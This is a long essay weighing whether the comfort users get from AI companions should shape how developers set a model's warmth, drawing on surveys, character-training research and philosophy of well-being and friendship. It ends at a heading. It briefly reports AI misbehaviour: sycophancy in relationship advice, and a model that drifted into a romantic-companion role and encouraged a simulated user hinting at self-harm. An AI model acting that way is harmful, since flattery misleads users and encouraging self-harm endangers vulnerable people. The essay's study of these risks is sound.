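# Whether the emotional value of AI companionship should count when developers design a model's personality

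## Companion use and how a model's personality is chosen

Companion use means talking to an AI system for company, affection or emotional support. Some people use dedicated apps such as Replika, where a user creates a friend or partner and talks with it for months. Others use general assistants such as ChatGPT, often after opening the program for another purpose. The companies that make these systems decide, within limits, how warm a model will sound. They disagree with their critics, and sometimes with their own users, about whether the comfort people take from that warmth should count in the decision.

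Suppose a user types, "I like talking to you more than to real people." The model could reply that it loves these talks too and will always be there. It could say it is glad the conversations help, and ask what has been hard about people lately. Or it could point out that it is a computer program and suggest calling a friend. Nobody at the company reads the message before the model replies, so the developer has to decide in advance which reply the model will tend to give. The same tendency shapes its replies to both a widower with no family nearby and a fifteen-year-old who has stopped seeing friends.

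*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, 27% valued the two about equally, and 59% preferred people.

The developer is choosing part of the model's personality here. A model's personality is its stable tone and manner, including its warmth, its humour, what it claims about itself and how readily it disagrees. The reply that professes love is an example of relationship-seeking, behaviour that invites a personal bond with the model.

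### Where a personality comes from

In pretraining, the first phase of training a language model, developers have it predict the next words of a vast number of documents. To predict the dialogue in a novel or a quarrel on a forum, the model has to become good at imitating the people in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these imitated characters personas, and propose that later training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss without supposing that he exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. If that is right, developers start with a model that can already imitate many human characters, some of them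 warm, rather than a neutral machine to which they add warmth.

Developers then post-train the model. In a common version, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers can use this to shape character as well as helpfulness. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic began doing so with Claude 3 in 2024, using a written list of principles (a "constitution") as part of the training data. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a public version of the method. For each of 11 personas, the researchers wrote a constitution by hand, generated pairs of better and worse answers for a small open model to learn from, and then trained the model further on text in which it reflected on its own character. They repeated the process on two other models.

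Developers can also target a single trait. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. To create training data, the company wrote artificial relationship scenarios, had the model answer each one twice, and had a second copy of Claude grade the answers against the constitution. In a stress test, the next model, Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data, because other things also changed between the two models.

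A written specification of how the model should behave guides its training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults. Tone is one of the loosest defaults, and the model may adjust it to the context without being asked. Truthfulness is a firmer default, which only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

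The remaining layers act on a finished model. A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation, and it can turn the same model into a brisk tax helper or a flirtatious companion. Memory features store details from past chats and feed them into later ones. Users can often set a tone or write their own instructions, but most don't. In Enock and Margetts's UK survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 75% of weekly users said they do not change the default tone. Even among the American companion users in the Elon survey, only 16% had customized their bot's personality. Developers therefore still choose the personality most users get, even if they hope to leave that choice to users.

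A model can also drift from the personality its developers chose. In its work on the Assistant Axis, Anthropic simulated thousands of conversations with three open-weight models and tracked their internal activity. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-style conversations where the simulated user disclosed something painful. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B gradually began acting as the user's romantic companion, then responded with encouragement when the user hinted at self-harm. Holding the relevant internal activity within its normal range prevented this. The rate of drift may be quite different in current commercial systems, since the users were simulated and the models are no longer new, but the drift appeared in the kind of conversation that companion use consists of.

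### Changing warmth without changing ability

Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and skill, so it is a poor place to adjust tone. System prompts, memory and user settings do not change the trained model, and a company can revise them quickly. Post-training on tone does change the model, but it does not have to reduce general ability. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the main experiment on this point, reports that models retrained for warmth kept their scores on general capability tests.

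They did become less reliable, however, making more errors and agreeing more with users who were wrong. Simply instructing a model to be warmer produced a similar trade-off. To check whether retraining itself was the cause, the researchers also retrained models on the same data in a cold tone. They report little or no loss of reliability in these models, although the changes in error rates ranged from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 13. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth was the cause. It argues that the retraining data may have caused the decline, and that the right comparison is a model trained on that data in no particular tone. If warmth itself reduces accuracy, developers have to accept more errors to give users comfort, but if a crude training method is at fault, a better one could provide both comfort and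 accuracy.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Companion apps sell an emotional bond with a character. Users pick the character's name, gender and temperament, and the app encourages them to return. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than ten million registered Replika users by 2023, about 40% of whom described their AI as a romantic partner or spouse. General assistants have other purposes, and some developers train them to be more reserved. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to be clear that it is an AI and to discourage romantic roleplay.

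Much companion use happens on general assistants. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while 8% had used Character.AI, the best-known app for talking to invented characters. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), this happens when someone asks for help with a task, mentions that the week has been awful, and gets a sympathetic answer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also describes social and emotional use as no longer confined to companion apps, though heavier users seem to account for a large part of it. Users become attached to general assistants too. Pang and colleagues note the outcry when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model inside a general assistant. A company therefore faces the same design decision even if it says its product is not a companion.

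### How common companion use is

Estimates differ widely, mostly because researchers ask about different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half of those adults use chatbots. Pew published the figures on emotional use in two charts, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* and, by age, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a survey of 2,028 people in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025.

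| Survey | Group | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults under 30 | Emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Any of seven purposes, from amusement to romantic chat, in the past six months | 27% |
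| AI Security Institute | UK participants | Emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
| AI Security Institute | UK participants | Emotional purposes every week | 8% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults | Any past use of a companion app | 20% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK weekly chatbot users | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |

Elon's 27% is the easiest figure to misread because it includes people who use AI only for amusement. Only 20% of that group said they use AI for companionship when lonely, which is about 5% of American adults online and close to Pew's 4%. But 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", which is about 10% of American adults online. A fair estimate is between 4% and 10% of American adults, and the low end is around ten million people.

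The British figure for companion apps is probably too high, because Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel on which 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in an Ipsos survey they cite. Nearly a third of those who had tried a companion app had used one only once or twice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collects figures for American teenagers that range from 13% who use AI for emotional support to 52% who regularly use it for companionship. Differences in the survey questions probably explain most of this gap.

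Company records can help check what people say about themselves. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) draws on about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over two weeks in April 2025. Researchers analysed them with Clio, an automated tool that reports patterns without exposing individual chats. They discarded requests to write stories, posts or similar content and kept the 131,484 conversations (2.9%) in which someone came with an emotional or psychological need, such as advice about other people, coaching, counselling, company or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The researchers also noticed that longer counselling and coaching chats sometimes turned into companionship, which the user had not originally sought.

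These are shares of conversations, and they understate the share of people. Someone who uses Claude forty times for work and once to talk about a divorce contributes one emotional conversation in forty-one, but a survey would count them as a person who uses it for emotional support. The conversations were also sorted imperfectly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with the automated label for conversation type 84.3% of the time in a sample of 100 conversations. Because companionship conversations are so rare, even a small amount of mislabelling could change their measured share considerably.

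Anthropic also compared the tone of users' first three messages with that of their last three. On average, users ended slightly more positive, although the most common result was no change. Part of the rise may occur because people describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly afterwards. The study did not follow users across conversations, so it cannot show lasting benefit or detect dependence, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its figures also do not apply to Replika, a product with the opposite aim.

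A later Anthropic sample, from March and April 2026, included about 639,000 conversations after filtering for unique users. People sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of them. This category is broader than the one behind the earlier 2.9% figure because it includes questions about careers, health and money, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Felt presence

Besides useful advice, many companion users describe a feeling that someone is there. Felt presence is this sense of someone listening and responding, whether or not anyone is. It is easy to confuse with the belief that the model is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own. But a user can feel accompanied by a program while believing that nobody is in it, just as a person can jump at a coat on a door while knowing that it is a coat. Neither the feeling nor the belief settles whether the model is conscious.

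People can feel cared for by an AI without believing that it cares about them. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language community, and link them to research in which users call such bonds genuine while acknowledging that the partner is artificial. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same combination in online discussions. One respondent to the Elon survey wrote that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does". Other users may believe that AI does care. In the same survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, though their answers don't show how literally they meant it.

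In the 1960s, people credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot script, with understanding them. Current systems have more features that add to this impression. A model seems attentive when it replies within seconds and takes up what the user has just said. Memory lets it bring up yesterday's worry again today, which makes the user feel known. A model that matches the user's mood seems to share it, and one that answers at four in the morning is available when friends are asleep. Pang and colleagues also point to smaller cues, such as the word "I" and a visible typing indicator. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and observation, so nobody can yet say how much each feature contributes.

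A developer could drop the typing indicator or train the model never to profess love. Speed and constant availability are harder to give up because they also make an assistant useful. Developers can probably strengthen or weaken users' sense that the model is present, but they are unlikely to be able to eliminate it.

### The question for developers

An emotional benefit is an improvement in how the user feels, such as less loneliness, more calm or a sense of being heard. People disagree about whether that benefit gives a developer a pro tanto reason (one that other considerations can outweigh) to make a model warmer, and about how strong any such reason is.

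Two replies to the user who prefers the model to real people could be equally honest and have the same effect on the user's friendships and the company's income, while one leaves the user feeling better. The developer should choose that reply if emotional benefit has any weight at all, and could choose either if it has none.

In practice, the more comforting reply may also make dependence more likely, meaning reliance that the user finds hard to give up and that damages other parts of life. It may also become manipulation, which is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of engaging it. A developer can therefore accept that comfort counts and still build a less warm model because it judges that the risks outweigh the comfort. Another might give comfort no weight in itself but build a warm model because adults asked for one.

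## Whether feeling better is a good in itself

The simplest argument for counting emotional benefit has two premises: relief from loneliness makes a person's life go better, and developers have a reason to provide whatever makes users' lives go better. If both are true, developers have a reason to provide that relief, though other reasons may outweigh it.

A widower with no family nearby might spend an hour one evening telling a general assistant about his wife. The model replies kindly and asks what she was like. He knows that he is talking to a program, and he goes to bed calmer than he has been all week. The calm may also be useful, if it helps him sleep better and feel able to ring an old friend in the morning. But feeling better is a good in itself only if the calm was worth having even if nothing came of it.

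Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, but they disagree about what it consists of. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted their answers into three kinds, and most philosophers still use that division.

### Three theories and one evening

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. They count any enjoyable experience as pleasure, however quiet, and any suffering as pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham valued an experience by its intensity and duration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. By that measure, the widower gained an hour of mild enjoyment and several hours of easier grief, and it doesn't matter that a program caused them. On this view, if a call to a friend would have left him calmer for longer, all he missed was the additional calm.

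John Stuart Mill was a hedonist, but he held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. A follower of Mill could rank an evening with an old friend above an evening with a model even if the two felt equally pleasant. Critics reply that this view is no longer hedonism, because something other than pleasantness makes one evening better than the other.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. By that measure, the conversation helped the widower if he wanted to get through the evening without dwelling on the empty house, but not if he wanted another person to know what his wife was like. On the standard view, a desire is satisfied only if what the person wanted actually happens, so feeling that someone knew her would not be enough, however pleasant the conversation.

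The simplest desire theory has trouble with desires that a product creates. Parfit imagined a free and endlessly available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning. Someone who took it would fulfil a strong desire every day for life, yet nobody has a reason to start. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or count only the desires people would have if they knew all the facts. The widower's calm counts as good on either view if he wants to live with his loss rather than be crushed by it. The same calm might fulfil no desire of a man who does not want to feel better yet, because that would seem disloyal.

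Objective list theorists hold that certain things, typically including friendship, knowledge and pleasure, are good for people whether or not they want them. The widower's calm counts as pleasure or freedom from suffering, and his knowledge is intact because he has no false belief about the model. But a list theorist will find friendship missing from the hour, because he did what people do with friends without making a friend. Whether a one-sided bond with a model could supply any part of that good is a separate dispute. Some list theorists add that a good benefits only those who enjoy or want it, so an hour with a dull but well-meaning neighbour might do the widower little good either.

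Most hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can therefore agree that his calm has some value, but they disagree about whether he is missing anything. A hedonist would say he is missing nothing except any greater pleasure he passed up. A desire theorist would say it depends on what he wants. A list theorist may think he lacks something important even if he never notices.

The disagreement affects what a developer would measure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes an index of the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. The widower's evening would improve his score. Critics of such measures object that a person can be free of suffering and still not flourish, so they would also ask about his friendships and sense of purpose. Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers who aim to improve well-being should be open about the assumptions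 they build in.

### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument that feelings are not all that matters is in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floats in a tank. Users choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. Inside, they believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so no one has to stay outside to care for others.

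Nozick expected readers to refuse and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or anything else. And they want contact with something deeper than a world other people made up.

In a 1989 version, Nozick made the choice binding for life and added a case without technology. A man takes pride in his art and is happy with his family. His critics and friends only pretend to admire the work, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would want such a life for their children, however happy it felt. The man wants the admiration and love to be real, and he enjoys them because he thinks they are.

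Both cases challenge the theory that only experience matters to well-being. If the machine offers better experiences than ordinary life and people are still right to refuse it, something besides experience must matter. Most philosophers would refuse. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey show 77% of 1,642 respondents declining to enter and 13% accepting.

But the argument about the widower assumes only that experience is one of the things that matter, and Nozick agreed. Nozick wrote that happiness can be precious while remaining "one important thing among others". Nozick also set aside the question of whether the experience machine would be better than an extremely bad life, and allowed that temporary use might give pleasures that are "quite acceptable in limited doses". Anyone who cites the machine to prove that a chatbot's comfort is worthless goes further than Nozick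 did. At most, the machine supports the view that such comfort leaves something out. How much it leaves out depends on how much people value reality for its own sake.

### Why people refuse the machine

People might refuse the experience machine because they dislike giving up the life they have, whether or not that life is real. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far were a simulation, and then to decide whether to leave it. Vlad's *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* reports the results.

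| What students learned about their real lives | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| Only that real life is not at all like the life they know | 59% |

If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, most students should have chosen to leave the machine, whatever life awaited them outside it. But each version of the study had only 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*, and the results don't show that reality doesn't matter. De Brigard made the machine the status quo, so any bias toward the status quo favoured staying, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Yet about half the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to leave, with no promise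 that those lives would be better.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. Students advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and had enjoyed that half far more. About 55% thought he would do best to choose the machine for the rest of his life, whereas 16% of a similar group would have entered the machine in Nozick's original scenario.

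Weijers later attributed about 16 percentage points of that rise to removing distractions from the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to making neither option the status quo. So attachment to the status quo accounts for less than a third of the rise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers concluded that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only experience matters.

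Rowland objected that the machine offers Boris both less reality and much more pleasure, so his choice tests two things at once. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose the real one. Respondents had no option to call the lives equal, but they had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, hedonists with even the slightest doubt about hedonism should also choose reality when they lose no pleasure by it. Rowland's survey suggests that people prefer reality when the pleasure is equal, but it doesn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for it.

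Rowland suggests that pleasure and reality are both good for people and that a large amount of pleasure can outweigh reality. This fits all of these results better than the view that reality always outweighs pleasure or the view that reality never matters. It also explains why so few of De Brigard's students would go back to prison for the sake of the truth.

Hedonists can also reply without relying on surveys, by explaining people's recoil from the experience machine in terms of pleasure. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, and they usually enjoy life less than people who care about real novels and real friends. A habit of caring about reality could therefore be worth having even if pleasure were the only good, and people with that habit would still firmly reject the machine when someone described it.

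Much of what people want from reality seems to be the particular people in it. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of 140 Americans said that accepting a permanent place in a personal machine would be best for them. Among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would never be in contact again, 68% would accept. The widower has already lost the person he most wants to talk to, and an hour with a model does not take anyone else away from him. A man who talks to a model every night while his wife sits in the next room is giving up far more.

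### How much of this applies to a chat

Using an AI companion resembles using Nozick's experience machine in some ways. A company designs the system to provide experiences people want, and the system adapts to each user. Users can feel that someone is present when, as far as anyone knows, nobody is. During a conversation, they are also interacting with something people made, which was Nozick's third objection to the machine.

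The widower's case lacks most of what makes the experience machine alarming, however. He can stop when he likes, and the rest of his life is still there. He remembers everything, including what the model is. Nozick's other two reasons for refusal hardly apply to him either. He is doing something when he puts his marriage into words, and a man who spends an evening remembering his wife is still a particular kind of person. He is also thinking about a marriage that was real. He is more like someone writing in a diary than someone in a tank, although the model replies and a diary does not.

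Hindriks and Douven's thought experiment is closer to the widower's situation. They replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. The encyclopedia argues that the pill raises a new question, because someone who takes it knows their circumstances but may have feelings that don't fit them. Nozick wanted emotions to be fitting too. If a model cheered the widower up on the day of the funeral, a critic could say that grief was the right response and that he was better off with it. That would be harder to say if the model gave him a calm evening months later, when he has nothing more to learn from grief and it only keeps him awake.

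These reassurances depend on the user. Someone who believes that the model loves him is closer to Nozick's deceived artist, since part of his happiness rests on a false belief. The reassurances also apply better to a single evening than to a habit. Vlad redesigns the machine to have short sessions, intact memory and a free exit, and argues that this version is more dangerous. People would try it for an hour out of curiosity, find ordinary life dull by comparison, neglect their friends and return because they were lonely. Vlad thinks Replika fits this description well.

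Vlad's account is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs behavioural evidence, which the thought experiment can't provide. If the account is correct, the widower's first evening still has value, but a series of such evenings could add up to a worse life. Developers would then have a serious harm to weigh against the comfort.

### From the user's good to the developer's reason

The argument's other premise links the user's well-being to what a developer should do. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) claims that every plausible ethical view holds that well-being matters. But well-being can matter without being a particular company's concern. The widower's well-being would also improve if his landlord sent him flowers, but few people think the landlord should take that into account.

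The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has doubted that people have a general duty to promote one another's well-being. He thinks they have duties to benefit others in specific ways, such as by relieving their pain. His view weakens the argument less than it seems to, because loneliness is painful. Someone who rejects a general duty of benevolence can still accept a reason to ease suffering that is nearby and easy to relieve.

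A developer is also more directly involved than the landlord, because it has already built something that will answer the widower, and that answer must have some tone. A cool reply will affect his evening as surely as a kind one. Critics who object that warm models may leave people lonelier already treat users' feelings as a reason for developers to act. They can consistently hold, as many people do, that preventing harm matters more than providing benefits, but they would need a further argument to show that the benefits don't count at all.

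Accepting the argument settles very little about what a developer should build. Suppose a warmer default personality made a thousand users a little calmer each evening but led ten to abandon their friends. A developer that counts the calm as a benefit may still reject the warmer default, because ten people losing their social lives could easily be worse than a thousand having slightly harder evenings.

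Counting the calm still makes a practical difference. A developer that recognizes it has given up something good has a reason to look for a way to keep most of the comfort at a lower risk. It might, for example, keep the model's patience and its questions about the wife but train the model never to say that it missed the user. But a large number of comforted users doesn't settle the matter, because their comfort still has to be weighed against the risk.

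Some pleasures arguably should not count at all. If a model helps a teenager mock a classmate and the teenager enjoys it, many people would say that the enjoyment, however intense, gives the developer no reason to allow the mockery. Anyone who wants to exclude the widower's comfort too has to explain what is wrong with it.

### Three ways to object

When critics say that comfort from a model isn't real, they may mean that it has no value, that it has less value than it seems to, or that its value shouldn't concern the developer. These claims have different consequences, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

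The best case that feeling better has no value in itself starts from a theory that Parfit found more plausible than hedonism or an objective list alone, which says that it is good for people to enjoy things worth enjoying. People gain little from knowledge that bores them or from delight in something worthless. A defender could add that being cared for is worth enjoying only when someone cares. If nobody does, the user has the enjoyment without the good that should accompany it, and on this view the two are valuable only together.

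This view is reasonable about joy, and it may be right about users who delight in a model's declarations of love. It is much weaker about relief. Pain seems bad for people whether or not it is about anything, so its absence doesn't need a worthy object either. A patient whose headache goes away after a tablet is better off, even though there is nothing admirable about the tablet. To deny that the widower gained anything, a critic would have to treat loneliness differently from a headache. The critic could argue that loneliness is a signal that a person needs company, and that silencing it is a mistake. But then the relief is harmful because of its consequences, which a hedonist could accept.

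It is easier to defend the claim that the comfort is worth less than it seems. Users judge a conversation just after finishing it, when it feels best. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised people's well-being in the moment more than writing a journal did, but left open whether the improvement lasts. A brief improvement is worth less than a lasting one. And if the widower would otherwise have called a friend, the benefit of the chat is only how much better it was for him than the call would have been, which could be negative.

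Someone who values things besides pleasure can lower the estimate further. Nozick pointed out that most people would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets sadder, even if the total happiness were the same, and would give up some happiness for that improvement over time. A hundred equally soothing evenings may not make the widower's life any better from one to the next. And if being known by another person is good in itself, the evenings also lacked that good.

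All of these are reasons to give the comfort less value. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) raises a different concern, that chatbots may reduce loneliness for a time and harm users in other ways. Developers should weigh such harms against the comfort separately. A developer that gives the comfort less value because it may cause isolation, and then also subtracts the isolation, has counted the same harm twice.

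The third objection is that a company should not pursue this comfort, even though it is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A person can have firm views about what makes a life good and still think it wrong to interfere with how others live. On this view, adults should find their own comforts, and nobody gave the company the role of improving their moods. The company also knows little about any one user's life and can only work with what it can measure. Gabriel and colleagues warn that optimising for a poor proxy for well-being can steer people away from a good life. For example, a model trained to raise mood scores might learn to cheer up users who need to grieve.

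This objection is a good reason not to make mood a training target, but a poor reason to ignore how a model's tone affects people. An architect can consider how much daylight tenants will get without managing their emotions, and a developer can likewise choose the kinder of two honest replies without trying to keep anyone happy. Many of the people who raise the objection would also have trouble applying it consistently. If a company has no business easing the widower's loneliness for an hour, which requires only the view that loneliness hurts, it would seem to have even less business urging him to see more people, which requires a view about which kind of life is better for him.

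## Whether comfort counts when nobody is there

Critics usually object to the widower's comfort because nobody cared about him. The model produced kind sentences about his wife, but no one felt sorry for him or hoped that he would sleep. Some critics conclude that he missed something valuable, the company of a friend, and others that he got something bad, a false impression that somebody was there.

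Both complaints assume that current models have no feelings or concerns of their own. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, a guest essay on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, Helton (2026) writes that few theorists seriously propose that they do, although some argue that models have beliefs or intentions.

### Why a model can't be a friend

Helton starts from the minimal condition that two individuals are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's own sake and this care disposes each to look after the other. A model's reassurance can do someone good, but if the model has no feelings or values, it doesn't care whether the person is all right.

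Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept this and add that the user can't be a friend to the model either. Being someone's friend means caring about their good for its own sake, and Lott and Hasselberger argue that a model has no good of its own to care about.

Lott and Hasselberger explain the idea by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car's good condition depends on what people want cars for. A camel maintains its own health by eating and breathing, and a vet can understand its heart without knowing that people ride camels. They group AI models with cars and staplers. An owner can want a stapler to work, but it would be absurd to want this for the stapler's sake.

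An obvious objection is that users love a character, while the stapler comparison concerns software. Lott and Hasselberger concede that the two differ. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot designed to sound miserable so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made it cheerful would improve the character's life but ruin the program. But they reply that companies also make the character to serve people, so a Replika companion that began insulting its user would be a faulty product, however authentic the insults seemed. They treat affection for fictional characters in the same way. Readers can be fond of Hermione Granger, but her good is fictional too.

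Lott and Hasselberger also deny that strong feeling is enough. Someone who claims to fear a water bottle but sees nothing dangerous about it isn't afraid in the usual sense, even if his heart is racing. Likewise, they think a user who understands what a model is can feel tenderly towards it without caring about it as a friend would.

The inference most open to doubt is that something made to serve a purpose has no good of its own. People breed guard dogs for a purpose, and a guard dog can still suffer. Lott and Hasselberger answer that a dog is a living being, whatever its breeders intended. That seems right, but then their argument depends mostly on the model's lack of life or experience, and little on its commercial purpose. The argument holds for current models if they have neither life nor experience.

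Even if the argument is sound, it concerns what a user can give. The widower wanted to talk about his wife, not look after the model, and the argument doesn't show that talking about her did him no good.

### The case that friendship is possible

In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) think that philosophers have made the requirements for friendship too strict. They defend a more flexible definition against four objections: that people can't see an AI as a friend, that such a friendship is too unequal to be good, that AI lacks the capacity to be a friend, and that AI friendships displace more valuable human ones. As part of their evidence that these friendships can be good, they point out that users feel supported. Weijers also ran several of the experience machine surveys.

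According to Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Munn and Weijers define friends as having positive intentions towards each other and mostly rewarding interactions, but friends don't need to feel anything. Munn and Weijers argue that people value a friend's feelings mainly as a sign of how the friend will act. If that is true, a companion that reliably means well and acts well lacks nothing essential to friendship.

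Prvulovich replies that a nurse can mean well and act well without being the patient's friend, even if the patient responds warmly. People also want a friend to have singled them out, and general goodwill doesn't provide that. This is a serious problem for AI friendship because a general assistant doesn't single out the widower. It would have been just as patient with anyone else who typed the same words. Prvulovich also doubts that an intention without consciousness is the kind people value.

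The philosopher John Danaher defends robot friendship in a different way. Nobody can look inside a friend's mind, so people judge their friends by consistent behaviour, and Danaher thinks it arbitrary to demand more of a machine. Prvulovich replies with a comparison to watching a play. The audience doesn't take an actor's tears for grief, because it knows how plays work, and people likewise know roughly how language models produce warm sentences. This is a good reply because a model trained to imitate human dialogue would write affectionately whether or not it felt anything, so its affectionate writing is weak evidence of feeling.

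The critics have the better case about friendship, but it has few implications for developers. Lott and Hasselberger don't deny that AI companions benefit some people, and Munn and Weijers can defend their view without claiming that current models feel sympathy. The two sides could agree about everything that happened to the widower that evening and still disagree about whether to call it friendship.

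### Comfort without a friend

Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher of well-being who wrote *Artificially Yours* (2026), takes a middle position in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*. Tiberius describes ideal friends as close, enjoying time together and caring about each other for the other's own sake, and says people value such a friendship for itself. Many human friendships fall short of this ideal but are still worth having because they are useful, fun or instructive. Tiberius thinks chatbots can't be ideal friends but can have value in these same ways.

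Tiberius also thinks that a world in which chatbots replaced human relationships would be a dystopia, however much fun the chatbots were. These views are consistent, just as crisps can be worth eating even though eating nothing else would be a disaster.

Lott and Hasselberger go further than Tiberius. They hold that genuine friendship is the only true solution to loneliness, so a technological fix for it is a "conceptual confusion". This doesn't follow from their account of care. A walking stick helps a man whose leg won't heal, and people can make one without confusing it with a leg. Similarly, a tool that can't be a friend might still make an evening without friends easier to bear.

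People already take comfort from many things that don't care about them. The Prindle Institute (2025) mentions celebrities, pet rocks, imaginary friends and Tamagotchi digital pets. Psychologists call these "social surrogates" when lonely people turn to them in place of company. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* also applies the term to favourite television shows.

People often feel better after writing in a diary, and few would call that relief worthless, even though a diary can't care about them. Unlike an AI companion, though, a diary doesn't reply, so it gives no impression of care that could turn out to be false.

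Pets are a harder comparison. The roboticist Kate Darling uses them to argue that people can care about something that doesn't care back, and she expects relationships with robots to add to the kinds people already have. Lott and Hasselberger object that a pet has a good of its own. Even a tortoise that is indifferent to its owner can be hungry or ill, so the owner has someone to look after. The user of a model does not. Companion use therefore lacks much of the value of keeping a tortoise, though it may still offer the pleasure of having something to come home to.

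A novel can console a reader who knows that its characters never existed. A defender of the critics could reply that the novel had an author, and that reading it puts the reader in touch with the author's mind. This is partly true of a model too, since it learned to write from people, but none of those people was writing to the widower.

Prayer is the most useful case for the critics. Many people who pray feel heard and are calmer afterwards, but calm is usually not why believers pray. Someone who became convinced that nobody was listening might find that prayer no longer helped. This person wanted to be heard, and valued the feeling of being heard because it seemed to show that someone was listening.

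The absence of a listener therefore limits the kind of value comfort can have, but it removes most of that value only for people whose comfort depends on being heard. A user who treats the model like a diary that replies loses little by knowing that nobody is listening, much less than a user who talks to it as a believer prays could lose.

### Deception and self-deception

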